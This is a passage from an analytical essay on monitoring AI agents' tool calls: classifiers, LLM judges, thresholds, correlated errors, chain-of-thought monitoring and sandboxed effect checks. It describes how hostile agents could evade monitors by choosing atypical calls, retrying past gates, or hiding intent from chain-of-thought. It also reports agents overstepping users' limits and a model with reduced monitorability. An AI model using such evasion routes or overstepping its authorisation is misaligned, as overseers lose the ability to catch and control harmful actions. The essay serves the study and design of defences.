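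Now suppose the company installs a hostile agent, and half of its calls are harmful. If the monitor's two rates stay the same, about 99 per cent of its alarms are genuine, whereas before, a reviewer could reasonably have expected an alarm to be false. The monitor also lets through 5,000 harmful calls in every 100,000.

The two rates would probably change, because designers measure a catch rate on examples of harmful calls from particular agents. Anthropic tuned its monitor to the cases it had, which were overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. An agent trying to avoid detection might choose calls that look quite different.

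### Judges for security-testing agents

Caldwell and colleagues measured how well language models detect tool calls that go beyond a user's request. They recorded 100 runs by security-testing agents built on five models, with 4,897 tool calls in total. In each task, the most direct route to the goal crossed a limit the user had set. Five professional penetration testers labelled every call, and a majority of them judged 7.7 per cent of the calls to be violations. Eight language models then judged each call as if it had not yet run, with five different amounts of context.

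The figures for the judge with the best overall score, GLM-5.2, and the one that caught the most violations, Claude Opus 4.8, are percentages:

| What the judge read | GLM-5.2: violations caught | GLM-5.2: alarms that were right | Opus 4.8: violations caught | Opus 4.8: alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rules and the proposed call | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 54.5 |
| The above and the user's request | 78.8 | 40.3 | 94.2 | 38.6 |
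| The above and earlier calls | 87.2 | 50.1 | 86.0 | 44.6 |
| The above and summaries of results | 86.3 | 50.7 | 85.5 | 44.5 |
| The whole transcript | 86.2 | 52.9 | 84.1 | 46.1 |

When they couldn't see the user's request, seven of the eight judges caught almost no violations. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that no policy written in advance can enforce the scope of a request. That is plausible, but the near-zero figures partly reflect the judges' instructions, which were to allow whatever stayed within the request. They couldn't check this and allowed almost everything. A judge that blocked whenever it was unsure would have caught nearly every violation but stopped nearly all the work, so it wouldn't have separated authorised calls from unauthorised ones either.

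Extra context did not always help. Opus caught fewer violations when it could read the earlier calls, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's catch rate dropped from 80.8 to 42.8 per cent. Perhaps a long run of sensible steps makes the next one look sensible too, although the experiment didn't test this.

At least one of the five experts disagreed with the others on 11.9 per cent of calls. On F1, a measure that combines the two kinds of percentage in the table, an expert scored 0.78 on average against the majority of the others, and the best judge scored 0.66. Some of the judges' errors therefore concern calls whose authorisation is unclear even to experts, but the judges also made mistakes that the experts did not.

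Caldwell and colleagues ran each judge once, in one field of work, and no agent in the data was trying to deceive a judge. They acknowledge that the extra context may be less useful when an attacker controls part of it.

### Permission classifiers for coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead, based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls because attackers can plant instructions there. So if an agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

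The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags a call, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 ordinary calls by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The first stage alone flagged 8.5 per cent of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6 per cent of the real cases. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

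In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Applied to the earlier example of 10 harmful calls in 100,000, the published rates give these results:

| Monitor | Harmful calls caught | Harmful calls missed | False alarms |
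|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 9.0 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Anthropic, first stage only | 9.3 | 0.7 | 8,500 |
| Anthropic, both stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | 400 |
| GLM-5.2 with request and earlier calls | 8.7 | 1.3 | 7,200 |
| Opus 4.8 with request only | 9.4 | 0.6 | 12,500 |

The table can't be used to rank the monitors, because the rates come from different kinds of work and the security tasks were designed to be difficult. It does show that the last few catches bring many more false alarms. In Anthropic's case, catching one more harmful call adds about 8,000.

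The miss rate was much higher in an outside test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study of 128 scenarios built around deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling a job. Such requests give a judge of authorisation the least evidence. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81.0 per cent. Claude Opus labelled the actions, with some human checking. A calculation from the published rates suggests that 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows some kinds of action without running it.

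### Choosing a threshold

In principle, costs determine the threshold. If a false alarm costs c and a harmful action costs H, the monitor should block whenever the probability of harm, p, satisfies

> p > c / (c + H).

If blocking a call costs £2 of somebody's time and a harmful call costs £20,000, the monitor should block any call it scores as having about a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm or higher. The formula works only if the scores are accurate at that level, meaning that about 1 in 10,000 calls with that score cause harm. Hardly anyone has enough examples of harm to check this.

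Designers tend to start from the rate of false alarms they can tolerate. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate for customer service agents in which ordinary code checks facts in the database, while a model answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. The gate counts an answer as "no" only when the model gives "yes" a probability of 5 per cent or less. The designers dropped any question that led to confident objections on more than 10 per cent of a tool's development calls. For the airline tasks, they switched off one check because it had flagged 26 per cent of the conversations that agents ended or handed to a human in tasks they otherwise solved.

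On the telecoms tasks, where agents often gave up too early, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points across eight models. The airline results were mixed. After two revisions, the gate lets the next proposal run without a check. This is sensible when the agent is merely careless, because a mistaken gate can't block it forever, but a hostile agent could get a harmful action through by proposing it repeatedly.

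### When monitors make the same mistakes

A second monitor helps only if it catches harmful calls that the first misses. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful calls and their errors are unrelated, only 1 per cent get past both, but if they miss the same calls, the second adds nothing to the catch rate. Either way, it usually adds false alarms.

Anthropic's figures show how much errors can overlap. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent).

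The classifier missed 116 commands. If its errors were unrelated to the testers' errors, the testers would have been expected to refuse about 16 of those, but they refused only 6. Adding a human reviewer would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The commands that got past the classifier were probably also harder for people to recognise.

Repeated attempts raise the opposite problem, because independent errors help the agent. If each version of a harmful call has a 10 per cent chance of passing, an agent that tries ten versions has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Auto mode therefore returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

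### Monitoring a sequence of actions

Some harm shows up only across several calls, as when an agent reads a token and later uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can continue the work if the alarm was false. A pause disrupts the work much less than cancelling the task would, so the designers can make the monitor more sensitive.

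Such a monitor may also read the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it acts. This is the most direct evidence available of the agent's intent. If the agent writes that it plans to hide a failed test, the monitor doesn't have to infer the plan from the commands. But this evidence comes from the agent itself, and how much it is worth can vary from one model to the next.

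OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports such a change. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which calls the decline in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the chain of thought. Astra could sometimes evade monitoring, but OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests that instructed it to do so.

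OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could be misbehaving less, its misbehaviour could be harder to see, or both. OpenAI's other evaluations, in which Astra was better at respecting security boundaries, support the first explanation. But to distinguish the two using flag counts, a company would need an independent measure of how much the monitor misses, and it would have to repeat that measurement for each new model.

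OpenAI responded by monitoring all use of Astra that involves tools, and it calls for methods that don't rely on the chain of thought. Anthropic's classifier already ignores the chain of thought, which makes it less vulnerable to a model's misleading explanations but also unable to use any honest admissions.

### Observed effects in place of suspicion

According to the argument, a monitor *must* rely on scores like these. One way to test this is to show a judge what an action does and measure how much the judge's decisions improve.

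Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, did this for shell commands. They point out that `make clean && make`, a routine way to rebuild a program, may delete only temporary files or may delete the source code, depending on a file that the command reads. Their system, Caper, handles each command as follows:

1. It saves the state of the sandbox and disconnects the network.
2. It runs the command and records changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of protected data such as passwords.
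3. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task.
4. If the model approves, the sandbox keeps the new state. Otherwise the system restores the saved state and gives the agent a reason.

The main test had 102 tasks in which a tool with a harmless name secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and the same command, but a harmless tool. The figures are percentages, and the same model made the decision in every row:

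| What the approver could read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 17.6 | 61.8 |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9 | 61.8 |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8 | 1.0 |

Without observed effects, the model could reduce harm only by being suspicious of almost everything. Predictions prevented at least as much harm as observations (the difference is four tasks), but they left the false alarms unchanged, while observations nearly eliminated them. In this test, the model was suspicious mostly because it lacked information that the system could get by running the command.

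The hidden harm was also unusually easy to recognise once the report showed it. The tool replaced the source code with a comment, and an approver can object to that without knowing much about the deployment request. An approver that read only the command and the effects, without the conversation, did even better, with 1.0 per cent harm and no false alarms. A fixed rule protecting the source files might have worked about as well.

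On a broader set of 682 tasks, which included leaked credentials and weakened security settings, Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's own classifier with Caper and reduced harmful outcomes from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent. This improvement was smaller, which suggests that many of the remaining decisions depended on more than the visible effects. The sandbox also can't show what a remote service would have done, or what the same tool might do on another day. Even with a complete report, a language model still had to decide whether the effects fitted the task.

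### Alternatives that reduce the need for judgement

Narrower permissions, fixed rules and undo windows let a monitor decide without a suspicion score. Auto mode depends heavily on such measures, although Anthropic presents it mainly as a classifier. The classifier scores every action except file reads and searches, which fixed rules allow, and edits inside the project folder, which are exempt because the user can review and reverse them with version control.

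Anthropic has since taken more decisions away from the classifier or given it more facts. Auto mode now blocks certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for them. The classifier receives the project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work, and information on whether the destination is public before code leaves the machine. Apollo Research, an outside safety company, had found attacks that the classifier missed. After Anthropic supplied more of these facts, the miss rate on Apollo's test attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

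Removing safe calls before they reach the judge also reduces the number of false alarms. Suppose fixed rules and undo windows handle 95,000 of the 100,000 calls, and all 10 harmful calls are among the 5,000 that remain. With the same rates as before, the judge raises 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones, and a person could check all 59 in two hours. The false-alarm rate would probably rise, because the remaining calls are the difficult ones. In the study that BestHub summarises, it was 19.8 per cent for all actions and 31.9 per cent for those that reached the classifier. Even at 32 per cent, the judge would raise about 1,600 false alarms on the 5,000 calls, compared with about 32,000 at the same rate on all 100,000.

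Human approval replaces one judge with another, and the human testers did poorly, refusing only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. This figure probably overstates the problem for careful reviewers, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison. But it is hard to dismiss the decline during the sessions, from about 17 per cent of dangerous commands refused early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

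People may judge better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans may need changing more often, so the gap doesn't prove that people read them more carefully. Still, a user can more easily tell whether a plan is what she wanted than whether the eightieth shell command is safe. Anthropic continues to recommend human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

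### Three layers of assurance

If several kinds of check are useful, the designers have to decide how to combine them. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that a safe agent needs three separate layers, because the relevant facts become available at three different times:

- The user layer compares the plan with the user's request, the rules and the limits of the user's authority, before anyone observes the surroundings.
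- The operational layer checks whether the present situation is one in which the designers have approved the agent to act.
- The functional layer monitors the action while it happens.

In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms without disturbing anyone's rest. The user layer rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours. The operational layer blocks a visit to Room 15, where a medical procedure is under way. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

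Each layer guarantees its part with some probability. If these probabilities are p_U, p_O and p_F, the chance that all three guarantees hold is at least

> p_U + p_O + p_F − 2.

If each of the three layers works 99 per cent of the time, the whole system is safe at least 97 per cent of the time. This bound doesn't assume that the layers fail independently. The worst case is when no two layers fail in the same run, because each failure then makes a different run unsafe. If the layers always fail together, the system is safe 99 per cent of the time. For two monitors looking for the same harm, failing together is the worst case, because the second monitor then catches nothing that the first one misses.

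The timing argument is convincing. Nobody can tell from a caregiver's instruction whether Room 15 will be closed, and no sensor reading can show whether the caregiver had the authority to give the instruction. It is less clear that the argument requires three separately certified components. Bensalem and colleagues reply that a single component that handled all three matters would have to contain the three stages anyway. This is probably true, but it makes their claim mostly about when to check, and designers could accept that claim without adopting this architecture.

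The probabilities are also missing. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that standard statistical methods don't apply directly, because each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, and that changing the language model requires estimating the probabilities again. The three-layer design therefore still depends on the agent, though it makes that dependence explicit.

For software, the layers separate the questions in the staging example quite well. The first check determines whether the user wanted the database deleted, the second looks up which environment the identifier belongs to, and the third makes the deletion conditional on that environment and keeps a copy for 48 hours. Only the first check needs a suspicion score, unless the user named the database so precisely that a program can match the request to the call.

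### What is left to judge

Computation can't resolve a vague request when the user never made the missing decision. For example, "clean up the old branches" leaves open which copies to delete and how old they must be. The agent can ask, and usually should before an irreversible action. But people use agents partly so that work can continue overnight, and an agent that asks about every ambiguity will get little done. A monitor has to judge which ambiguities matter enough to justify interrupting someone.

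Disclosure is harder, because an undo window cannot repair a mistake and a query may not settle whether the information should be shared. Suppose a customer asks for "everything about my account", and the account also contains her former husband's new address. Narrow permissions can keep other customers' records away from the agent, and a fixed rule can require that the reply go to the address on file. Both safeguards would allow the message, even though it gives her information that he may not want her to have. If nobody wrote a rule about joint accounts, something has to read the message and notice the problem.

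A similar difficulty arises when an agent acts in other people's systems and the monitor can neither copy those systems nor limit what the agent does there. An agent that negotiates with a supplier, for example, has to make offers, and a spending limit caps the loss without showing whether a particular offer is sensible. The monitor can at least score how suspicious an offer is by comparing it with what the user asked for. The score's accuracy depends on the model that makes the judgement, how clearly the user described the task, and how often the agent makes bad offers.
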